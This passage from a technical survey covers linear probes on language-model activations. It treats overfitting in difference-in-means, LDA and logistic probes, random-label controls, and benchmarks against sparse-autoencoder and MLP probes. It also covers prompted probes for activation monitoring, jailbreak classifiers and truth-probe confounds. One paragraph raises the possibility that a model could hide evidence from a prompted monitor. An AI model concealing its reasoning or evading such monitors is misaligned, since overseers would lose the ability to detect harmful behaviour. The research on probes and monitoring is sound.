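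The minimum-norm weight vector that fits the labels exactly is $w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the activations and $y$ contains the ±1 labels. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this formula to show that data are separable when the dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$. It also links the maximum-margin separator to the difference in means. In high dimensions, independent isotropic vectors are almost perpendicular, so $XX^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity and $w$ is close to a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is proportional to the difference in means when the classes are balanced. For such vectors with random labels, $n$ = 400 and $d$ = 4,096, the cosine similarity between $w$ and the difference in means would be about 0.95. The choice of penalty matters much more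 when a few directions hold most of the variance.

### The difference in means can fit noise too

The difference in means estimates only two averages, and one might expect that to protect it from fitting noise. It doesn't. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with each coordinate an independent standard normal variable, and the labels are random with half of them positive. The direction is

$$w = \mu_+-\mu_- = \frac{2}{n}\sum_j y_j x_j.$$

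Multiplying example $i$'s score by its label gives a number that is positive when the probe is right:

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) = \frac{2}{n}\Big(\lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} y_i y_j\, x_i\cdot x_j\Big).$$

The term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ is there because example $i$ helped to set the mean of its own class. It is always positive and close to $d$. The sum over the other examples has mean zero. Each of its $n-1$ terms has variance $d$, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{nd}$. The threshold halfway between the class means is close enough to zero to ignore, and the training accuracy is therefore about

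$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{nd}}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right).$$

For $d$ = 4,096 and $n$ = 400 this is $\Phi(3.2)$, or 99.9%, even though there is nothing to learn.

| Examples ($d$ = 4,096) | Training accuracy of difference in means on random labels | Share of labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 98.5% |
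| 40,000 | 63% | practically 0% |

Accuracy on new examples would be 50% in every row. The difference in means fits noise less readily than an unpenalised probe, but the two are hard to tell apart at 400 examples.

If there is a real signal, with the class means 4 standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is 97.7%. A difference-in-means probe trained on 400 examples would score above 99.9% on its training set and about 86% on new data. With random labels, its training accuracy was almost the same, but its accuracy on new data was 50%.

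Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and this weakens the effect. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the mean of $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and the variance of $x_i\cdot x_j$ is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. The formula then becomes roughly

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/n}\right), \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}.$$

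The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if the variance is the same in every direction and approaches 1 if a single direction holds all of it. If ten of the 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, the effective dimension is about 250, and training accuracy on 400 random labels drops to about 78%. Unpenalised logistic regression would still fit those labels perfectly, because separability depends on whether the examples are in general position, and low-variance directions count as much as the others. Using low-variance directions takes large weights, however, so a penalty discourages it.

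### Why LDA needs more examples than dimensions

LDA has a more basic problem with small samples, because it has to invert an estimate of the within-class covariance. Once the two class means are subtracted, $n$ examples vary in at most $n-2$ directions. With 400 examples and $d$ = 4,096, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,698 directions. LDA divides by variance, so these directions would get infinite weight.

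One workaround, the pseudo-inverse, discards all the zero-variance directions, and with them most of the difference between the means. Adding a tiny amount of shrinkage instead puts nearly all the weight on those directions. The positive training examples then all get almost the same score, and the negative ones all get almost the same lower score. The classes look perfectly separated in the training set, but new examples will not get those two scores.

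Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, `naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared LDA with naive Bayes for two Gaussian classes. Naive Bayes estimates the variance of each coordinate but ignores correlations, so it gives the difference in means if the variances are equal. When the number of dimensions $d$ grows faster than the number of examples $n$, naive Bayes does far better than LDA under broad conditions. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) summarises their proof that LDA's error rate tends to one half, which is no better than guessing, as $d/n$ grows without bound.

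Having slightly more examples than dimensions is not enough either. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) shows that with isotropic noise, LDA's accuracy has the same formula as that of naive Bayes, except that the number inside $\Phi$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. For classes again 4 standard deviations apart, with $d$ = 4,096 and 5,000 examples, the difference in means would reach about 97% accuracy on new data, and LDA about 78%. With strongly correlated coordinates, LDA can be more accurate than the difference in means, as it was in the earlier two-dimensional example. A linear probe on 400 examples usually can't estimate thousands of correlations, but it may be able to estimate the few largest, and an intermediate penalty or amount of shrinkage is meant to do this.

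### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied the random-label control mentioned earlier to part-of-speech probes. The probes predicted the part of speech of each word in newspaper text from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only learn the tags by memorising them. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

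| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The real-task accuracies are almost identical, so they alone give no reason to prefer any of these probes. The control shows that the MLP with its default 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a lot.

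Hewitt and Liang then tried six ways to make probes less flexible. At some settings, an L2 penalty, fewer hidden units and, for parts of speech, fewer training sentences raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular method, did not do so reliably, and neither did stopping training early. They also found that regularising only until training and test accuracy agree is not enough for selectivity. This makes sense because they measured control accuracy on new sentences, where the same words recur with the same random tags, so a probe that has memorised those tags can still predict them.

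Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. It found that replacing the trained model with a randomly initialised one substantially lowered control accuracy for all three methods tested. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the vectors. This is a problem for comparisons between layers or models, but not for comparisons of two probes on the same vectors.

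Shuffling labels between whole examples is a simpler control because it leaves no word-to-label rule to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for probes on small networks trained on tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). The control probes for parity scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Memorisation is therefore not a plausible explanation for the real probes' accuracy.

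### Choosing the penalty with held-out data

*RAPTOR* tunes the penalty separately for each layer. It rescales every coordinate to unit variance, fits logistic regression at 100 penalty strengths, and keeps the strength with the highest validation accuracy. It then refits on the training and validation data together. Its baselines include the same classifier at a fixed penalty of $1/n$ and a difference-in-means probe. In *RAPTOR*'s scaling, $1/n$ is also the default of scikit-learn, the Python library that many researchers use to train probes. The tuned penalty could be up to 10,000 times stronger than this default or 100 times weaker.

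Across six models and six datasets, the tuned probe averaged 86.6% test accuracy at the layer chosen on validation data, compared with 83.6% for the fixed-penalty probe and 82.7% for the difference in means. Which of the latter two did better depended on the dataset. On sarcastic headlines, the fixed-penalty probe beat the difference in means for all six models, by 3 to 6 points. On Common, a harder set of general claims where no probe got much above 75%, the difference in means won for all six. The tuned probe beat both on Common for all six models, and its lead over the difference in means was 3 to 4 points. These results fit the theory that when the classes overlap a lot, a weak penalty lets the probe fit accidents of the sample, while the two class averages leave out too much information.

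The tuning also affects how stable the direction is. *RAPTOR* repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples, retrained, and compared the directions by cosine similarity. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.99 for the difference in means, 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. This test is lenient, because any two of the retraining runs share about 80% of their examples, and it doesn't show whether a stable direction is the right one.

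To explain these results, *RAPTOR* analyses a model in which the activations form one round Gaussian cloud and a logistic rule along a true direction $v$ generates the labels. It splits the fitted weights into a part along $v$, of size $\alpha$, and a part perpendicular to $v$, of size $\sigma$, which is noise. As $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, both sizes settle to values that depend only on $n/d$, $\lambda$ and the strength of the signal. Test accuracy rises with $\alpha/\sigma$, and two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of about

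$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\alpha=\sigma$ this is 0.5, and with $\alpha = 3\sigma$ it is 0.9. The penalty changes both sizes, and in theory the best $\lambda$ can lie between the extremes. The earlier result, that an infinite penalty is best, was for a different model with two separate round clouds.

The paper also tested whether accuracy on real activations follows $n/d$ as predicted, using six sample sizes in each of 12 settings. The predicted and actual accuracies had a median rank correlation of 0.86. This is weaker support than it seems because each setting had a fixed dimension, so the test can't separate the effect of $n/d$ from the effect of having more examples. The reported correlations are also the highest across a range of penalties.

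### Sampling noise and confounds

So far the errors have come from the accidents of a particular sample. A probe can also learn a confound, and people often call both problems overfitting. With the notation of the previous section, the difference in means estimated from $n$ balanced examples is

$$\hat\delta = 2\theta_t + \Delta\,\theta_f + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the truth direction, $\theta_f$ is the direction of a confound, and $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise. With isotropic noise of unit variance, the length of $\varepsilon$ is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. At $d$ = 4,096 that is 6.4 for 400 examples, longer than the truth term if $\theta_t$ has length 1, and 0.64 for 40,000. The confound term stays the same size however many examples one collects from the same source.

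Testing on held-out data from that source exposes the sampling noise but not the confound. The noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the new examples and only adds error to their scores, while the confound still correlates with the label and raises held-out accuracy. For example, if every true statement in a dataset is short and every false one is long, a probe for length will perfectly classify the held-out statements in a random train-test split.

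A stronger penalty can stop a probe from fitting sampling noise, but one that is too strong also suppresses useful corrections for nuisance features. A penalty changes which confounds the probe picks up, but can't reliably remove them. A very strong penalty turns the LDA direction into the difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional examples, that direction did better when a confound reversed if the confound varied very little within each class, and worse if it varied a lot. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation data from the same source doesn't help choose between confounds, since it favours any that improve the validation score.

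Keeping related examples together when splitting the data can reveal some confounds. *RAPTOR* did this for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, so that no subject appeared in both training and test data. Perhaps unexpectedly, the tuned probe's average accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8%. The average for xRFM, a non-linear method, rose by more than 3 points, which removed the tuned probe's lead. Accuracy may have risen because the same subject often appears in both a true and a false claim, so memorising a subject's label from training would lower accuracy under a random split.

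A researcher who suspects a specific confound can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's hidden states would recover and which would fail. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have learned position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something besides position. This control would not rule out other confounds that varied among states at the same position, such as question difficulty.

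## Benchmarks of linear probes against more complex classifiers

With up to a few thousand labelled examples, more flexible classifiers rarely outperform linear probes on the same activations, even though a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of them. Larger improvements have come from giving a linear probe different activations, for example by first asking the model a question about the text.

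### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. They needed strong conventional probes for comparison, and the results for those probes matter at least as much here. They collected 113 two-class datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main probes all read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, where the conventional methods did best. The researchers compared five conventional methods, trying ten settings for each.

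| Method | How it classifies an activation | What they tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | weighted sum of all coordinates | L2 penalty, over ten orders of magnitude |
| PCA regression | unpenalised logistic regression on the directions of highest variance | number of directions, up to 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | vote among the most similar training examples | number of neighbours |
| XGBoost | sum of many small decision trees | number and depth of trees, learning rate and others |
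| MLP | neural network with 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16 to 64 units | depth, width, learning rate, penalty |

Only the first two of the five methods are linear. With up to 1,024 training examples, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method.

The geometry of activations probably explains part of this. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, but a feature such as truth usually lies along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates. Nearest neighbours relies on distances, which the strongest nuisance features dominate. The MLP has neither limitation and could imitate any linear probe, so where it does worse, it must be because it is difficult to fit. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe can already fit almost any labelling of 1,024 examples without the MLP's extra flexibility.

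Logistic regression wins most often, but not necessarily by much. On many of the datasets, such as spam and fake news, it scores above 0.99, so other methods can barely improve on it. The comparison also doesn't rule out that an MLP trained on a hundred times more data would find something that logistic regression misses. Difference-in-means probes weren't included, although the strongest penalties tested may bring logistic regression close to them.

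### Sparse-autoencoder probes

A sparse autoencoder gives each activation a list of *latents*, the strengths of the directions in its dictionary, most of which are zero for any given token. Kantamneni and colleagues took the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted logistic regression to those. The score is

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i \in I} v_i\, z_i(x), \qquad z_i(x) = \begin{cases} u_i\cdot x + c_i & \text{if this exceeds a threshold}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

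where $I$ is the set of chosen latents. The autoencoder fixes $u_i$, $c_i$ and the thresholds, and the labelled data determine only $I$, $v_i$ and $b$. This is an MLP with one hidden layer, except that the hidden layer was learned in advance from unlabelled text. If the latents correspond to real concepts, such a probe should need fewer examples and have less opportunity to fit noise.

To test this, the researchers simulated choosing a method without seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the set of methods and chose again. The change in test AUROC measures the value of having the new probes available, and it can be negative. With 1,024 examples, about 205 went to validation, and an AUROC of 0.9 on that many balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.02.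 Adding more methods increases the chance of picking one that scored well on validation by luck.

Choosing a probe on validation data only makes sense if those data resemble the test data. So when the labels were corrupted or the test texts came from a different source, the study compared logistic regression directly with a single sparse-autoencoder probe.

| Condition | What they varied | Average effect of sparse-autoencoder probes |
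|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 examples, balanced classes | slightly negative |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | no gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | no gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | no gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | worse than logistic regression |

Based on validation scores, the researchers chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets in standard conditions. In the harder conditions, they chose one for up to 40 datasets, but still found no average gain. With very few examples, these choices mean little because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the sparse autoencoder. The results for scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data replicated on Llama-3.1-8B.

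The shifted tests changed the language of three datasets, altered names or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters in three more, and used harder versions of two standard language tasks. Logistic regression generally transferred better than the probe on sparse autoencoder latents. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts. It responded to the English phrase more strongly than to translations into any of 15 other languages, and not at all to the French one. The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and removed the less relevant ones. This raised AUROC on two of three shifted datasets, but only by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. So the main problem was that the relevant latents were too narrow, not that the probe had picked up irrelevant ones. Because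 the tests covered only eight datasets, three of them translated, the results are evidence about sparse autoencoders and changes of language more than about distribution shift in general.

### Where sparse autoencoders helped

The best evidence for sparse autoencoder probes came from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent often activated on ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. They then trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. All had about the same accuracy overall, but on the sentences where the vote differed from CoLA's label, the classifier using only that latent was the most accurate and logistic regression was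 considerably less accurate.

This shows that a classifier with almost no parameters to fit can resist bad labels, but the advantage is narrower than it may seem. If overall accuracy is equal, the latent must lose 3 points on the rest of the sentences for every 9 it gains on the disputed quarter. The new labels may also be wrong, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with CoLA on only 13% of sentences. The logistic regression probe's most confident "errors" included many of the same kind of ungrammatical sentence, so a researcher could have found the labelling problem without a sparse autoencoder.

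A dataset of human and ChatGPT text had a similar confound. One latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The logistic regression probe also responded to punctuation when run on a large collection of other text. Another latent, which appeared to track text length, scored about 0.99 on three datasets of news topics. These confounds affect how to interpret the whole benchmark, because a probe can score well on such a dataset without detecting the property that the labels describe.

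The results also depend on whether the competing probes use the same tokens. Using only the last token, sparse-autoencoder probes beat the conventional ones on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a probe that learns how to weight each token's raw activations. So more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that used all the tokens with one that used only the last.

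### Asking the model first

Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reached a more favourable view of sparse autoencoders in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), and found another method that was often better still. They worked with a version of GPT-4o on four tasks. Two were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts. The third was telling GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and the fourth was classifying about 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

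Their *prompted probe* is an ordinary linear probe, but they follow the passage with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and tell the model to answer yes or no. The probe reads the last token's activation, just before the model would answer. Because each token can draw on everything before it, the question leads the model to gather the relevant information from the passage at the last token. A plain last-token probe depends on whatever the model happened to compute there without a question.

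This method requires an extra pass through the model. If the question comes only after the passage, the model can process the passage once for all categories, so $N$ categories with a passage of $L$ tokens and questions of $q$ tokens add about $L + Nq$ tokens. For example, a 500-token passage and ten categories with 30-token questions add 800 tokens. Putting each question before the passage as well improved the results only slightly, and it requires a separate pass for each category, which adds more than 5,300 tokens in the same example.

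Sparse-autoencoder probes shift computation to an earlier stage, when a researcher trains the autoencoder once. The one Tillman and Mossing used had about 512,000 latents and was trained on about 144 billion tokens. To build the probe, they took each latent's maximum activation over the passage, kept roughly the 1,000 latents with the largest difference in class means, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

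| Method | Extra cost for each passage | Cost in advance | Compared with a plain last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without a probe | pass over passage and question | none | strong when labels are few, but much worse on SimpleQA |
| Prompted probe | pass over passage and question | labelled examples | better, by most when labels are few |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | computing the latents | labelled examples and autoencoder training | generally better, except on film reviews with few labels |

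Even the full training set in this study was fairly small, with about 600 positive examples for harassment and 900 for violence if positives were spread evenly between training and test data. With all the data, prompted and sparse-autoencoder probes performed about equally well, and even the plain probe could beat asking the model. Combining the first two kinds of probe helped little, which suggests that both recover the same information.

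The plain probe performed best with a regularization penalty a thousand times stronger than scikit-learn's default. Comparisons that use a linear probe at default settings may therefore be testing complex classifiers against an overfitted probe.

To test generalisation, they trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also split the data into multi-turn conversations and other text, training on one and testing on the other. Running both tests on two categories gave four cases. Among probes that did equally well on data like their training data, the prompted probe matched or beat the plain probe on new data in all four cases, while the sparse-autoencoder probe did worse than the plain one in two. The sparse-autoencoder probe had particular trouble when trained on English, as such probes did in the benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues.

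The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tillman and Mossing compared sparse-autoencoder probes that read every token with plain probes that read only the last one, and did not try the learned weighting of tokens that removed much of the advantage in the other benchmark. The advantage they found may therefore come partly from reading more tokens. Film reviews fit this explanation, since much of their sentiment seems to be available at the last token already, and taking the maximum over tokens made the probe worse when labels were few. But Tillman and Mossing had also trained their autoencoder further on conversations, so it may have suited the moderation passages better.

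A drawback of prompted probing is that a model trying to hide something might conceal the evidence when asked whether its output is harmful. A plain probe on activations from the original conversation gives the model no such cue. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility but found no sign of it on SimpleQA, where wrong answers are mistakes that GPT-4o had no evident incentive to conceal. They also note that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

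### Predicting whether a model will succeed

A more direct test of linearity is to train a linear probe and an MLP on the same activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this to predict whether a model will solve a maths or coding problem before it starts to answer. A system could use these predictions to send easy problems to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The linear probe was logistic regression with an L2 penalty, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 256 units, which gives it about 256 times as many weights. They used validation data to choose the layer, token and penalty for both.

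| Model and task | Linear (AUROC) | MLP (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths, single answer | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths, single answer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, single answer | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, majority of five answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, medium reasoning | 0.70 | 0.67 |
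| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, code, high reasoning | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The linear probe scored higher in 11 of the paper's 15 such comparisons, the MLP scored higher in three, and they tied in one. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe's score of 0.91 shows that the activations contain the information, but the MLP scored only 0.56. An MLP can represent any linear function, so it must have failed to learn this one from the coding task, which had only 458 training problems.

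Lugoloobi and colleagues were most interested in one exception, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. On maths, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the effort increased, while the MLP still reached 0.76 at the highest level. They suggest that with longer reasoning, the information remains in the activations but becomes harder to read linearly.

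The evidence that the information becomes non-linear at high reasoning effort is weak. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of them at high effort, which leaves two failures. If one of those two moved from the bottom of a probe's ranking to the top, the probe's AUROC on AIME would change by 0.5 and its three-way average by 0.17, which is more than the gap between the probes. The MLP also scored lower than the linear probe at medium effort. And when the task was to predict the model's success rate on competition problems instead of a single outcome, the correlation at high effort was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the MLP, the opposite of what one would expect if the information had become non-linear.

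A simpler explanation for the linear probe's decline is that success at high effort depends more on what happens during the reasoning. No classifier can read from the initial activations what the model has not yet worked out. The same linear method predicted how hard people find the problems with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 at every effort level, so the activations had not become harder to read in general.

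### Retraining part of the network

All the classifiers so far leave the model unchanged. Another option is to retrain the model so that its activations separate the classes better. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters to train by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and training only those two. At rank 16, it trains about 131,000 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe, and an adapter usually covers many matrices.

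Fabien Roger, who has compared probes with other defences against jailbreaks, wrote in an online discussion that a LoRA-based classifier had performed worse than a linear probe when he tried it. He called it a quick attempt, gave no figures, and said that he might not have searched enough settings or tried enough techniques, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is worse in general. His explanation is still plausible. Even a weakly regularised linear probe easily classifies its whole training set correctly, so extra capacity can't improve the fit there and may only add ways to depend on quirks of the training data. A training term that keeps the model's other activations the same might limit this, but he hadn't tried one.

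Retraining can work better with more tuning. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng, Roger and colleagues, reports that retraining only a model's last layer to detect jailbreaks beat using separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Their linear probes matched a separate classifier about 2% of the model's size, with almost no additional compute. A tuned classifier with more capacity can therefore extract a good deal of information that a linear probe misses, at least when it can change how the network computes its final activations.

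### What a complex probe's success is evidence of

Many interpretability researchers prefer linear probes even when an MLP is more accurate, because they want to know what the model has computed, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the related worry that a probe memorises its labels. But a probe can also learn to compute something that the model never did, and do so correctly on new data.

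The earlier example of negated statements shows how little this takes. From a layer that stores only $a$ (whether the city matches the country) and $b$ (whether the statement is plain or negated), no linear probe can fully recover truth, which is their product. An MLP with two hidden units can, because

$$ab = \max(0,\,a+b) + \max(0,\,-a-b) - 1.$$

If a statement's truth depends on two features together, an MLP probe would report truth with 100% accuracy at a layer where the network has not yet combined them. A researcher using the MLP to find the layer at which the model computes truth would therefore pick one that is too early, whereas the linear probe would identify the correct layer.

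A non-linear probe's success can also hide a simpler description. Researchers at first needed non-linear probes to recover which squares held black and white pieces from Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on half the turns and "theirs" on the other half. The average activations for black and white pieces can therefore be nearly the same, so a linear probe for colour has almost no difference to detect. The non-linear probe had to combine ownership with whose turn it was, another XOR pattern, and this obscured how the network represented the board.

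This objection also applies to linear probes. A linear probe performs the last step of a computation too, and what it reads may only correlate with the concept. Linear and more complex probes differ in degree, depending on how much of the computation the probe could plausibly do alone. A small MLP can multiply two features, but it contains no information about which country Toronto is in. If it can classify statements about cities that weren't in its training data, most of the knowledge must still come from the model.

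A detector can work equally well whether the model or the probe does the final multiplication, as long as the result is correct. To catch harmful requests, a developer should use whichever classifier catches the most at an acceptable false alarm rate and cost. By that standard, Pimentel and colleagues' advice to train the most accurate probe available is reasonable, provided the probe is also accurate on the data the detector will be used on.

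Under that condition, part of the argument for simple probes still holds. An MLP can learn every confound that a linear probe can, plus any that depend on a combination of features, and both kinds will raise its accuracy on validation data from the same source. For a lie detector, it may also matter what the model itself represents. A probe that computes whether a statement is true from simple features may do well on statements about cities, where its designers can check the labels. On questions that people can't answer, it is useful only if it reads what the model has computed, and no labelled test set can directly confirm that it does.

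## Experiments on true and false statements

Researchers often test truth probes on simple factual statements, because the labels are easy to check and the topic and grammar are easy to change. In early experiments, classifiers that recognised true statements on new topics did worse than chance on statements containing "not". Much of this failure comes from a single confound, which a balanced training set can cancel. The evidence on transfer to other kinds of question is more mixed.

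### Classifiers that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that a classifier trained on the activations of Meta's language model OPT-6.7B could tell true statements from false ones, even on topics left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA-30B and got similar results. They then negated some of the statements, so "The earth orbits the sun", labeled true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", labeled false.

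| Training statements | Plain facts | Negated facts | Plain companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, from the other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| Plain, from all topics, plus negations from the other of these two | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

The ranges cover the three layers tested. An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the classifiers often gave a negated statement the same label as its plain version. The classifiers were MLPs with three hidden layers, so the limits of a linear boundary can't explain these errors.

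Adding negated statements about companies to the training data helped only a little on negated facts, even though the training data also included the plain versions of those facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in plain statements. But only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements, about 3%, were negated, so a classifier could ignore the word "not" with little effect on its training accuracy. They also used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, whereas later studies mostly use middle layers, where true and false statements tend to be further apart.

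CCS, the method that needs no truth labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of statements and their negations, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible accuracy. A probe can give the two statements in each pair confident, opposite scores just by detecting "not", and the trained probes usually did this. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Subtracting each group's mean activation beforehand did not stop the probes from detecting the word, though it is supposed to.

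They also raised a more general objection. Researchers can only train and test a probe on statements that they can label with confidence. Among those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online, so a probe for any of these would look like a truth probe. Where a label follows a popular misconception, a probe for common belief would even score higher than a probe for truth. Training a probe without labels, as CCS does, doesn't solve this. CCS requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1, but the probability that a statement is "true and widely believed" and the probability that it isn't also sum to 1.

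### Separating truth from text probability

Marks and Tegmark answered part of this objection with cleaner data. Each of their main datasets uses a single template, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so little varies within a dataset except truth. In the dataset about cities, each country appears equally often in true and false statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. For variety, they added statements joined by "and" or "or", along with three messier datasets from earlier papers.

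The negated sets help separate truth from text probability. The correlation between the two reverses when statements about cities are negated. The reversal is even stronger for Spanish translations, where the correlation goes from 0.95 to −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also built a set unrelated to facts, called *likely*. It contains 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B generated, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on *likely* should learn only text probability.

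*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested how well a classifier could predict the truth labels from the wording alone, without a language model. The classifier scored close to 50% on most of the truth datasets, so Marks and Tegmark had removed most of the obvious clues.

In plots of the activations along the two directions of highest variance, true and false statements from a single dataset formed separate groups in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. But the direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70B model they agreed. For plain and negated statements about cities, the 13B model's directions were opposite in the early layers, roughly perpendicular by layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

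Marks and Tegmark suggested that this happens because the model represents both truth and a feature such as "close association", whose correlation with truth reverses in negated statements.

### The confound that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula and fitted it to data. They collected six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals, each in a plain and a negated version. They then approximated each activation as

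$$x \approx \mu_i + y\,t_G + y\,p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean activation of dataset $i$, $y$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The *general truth direction* $t_G$ points from false to true in both versions. The *polarity-sensitive direction* $t_P$ points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the earlier example about Paris, $yp$ is the feature $a$, which recorded whether the city is in the country, and $y$ is the product $ab$.

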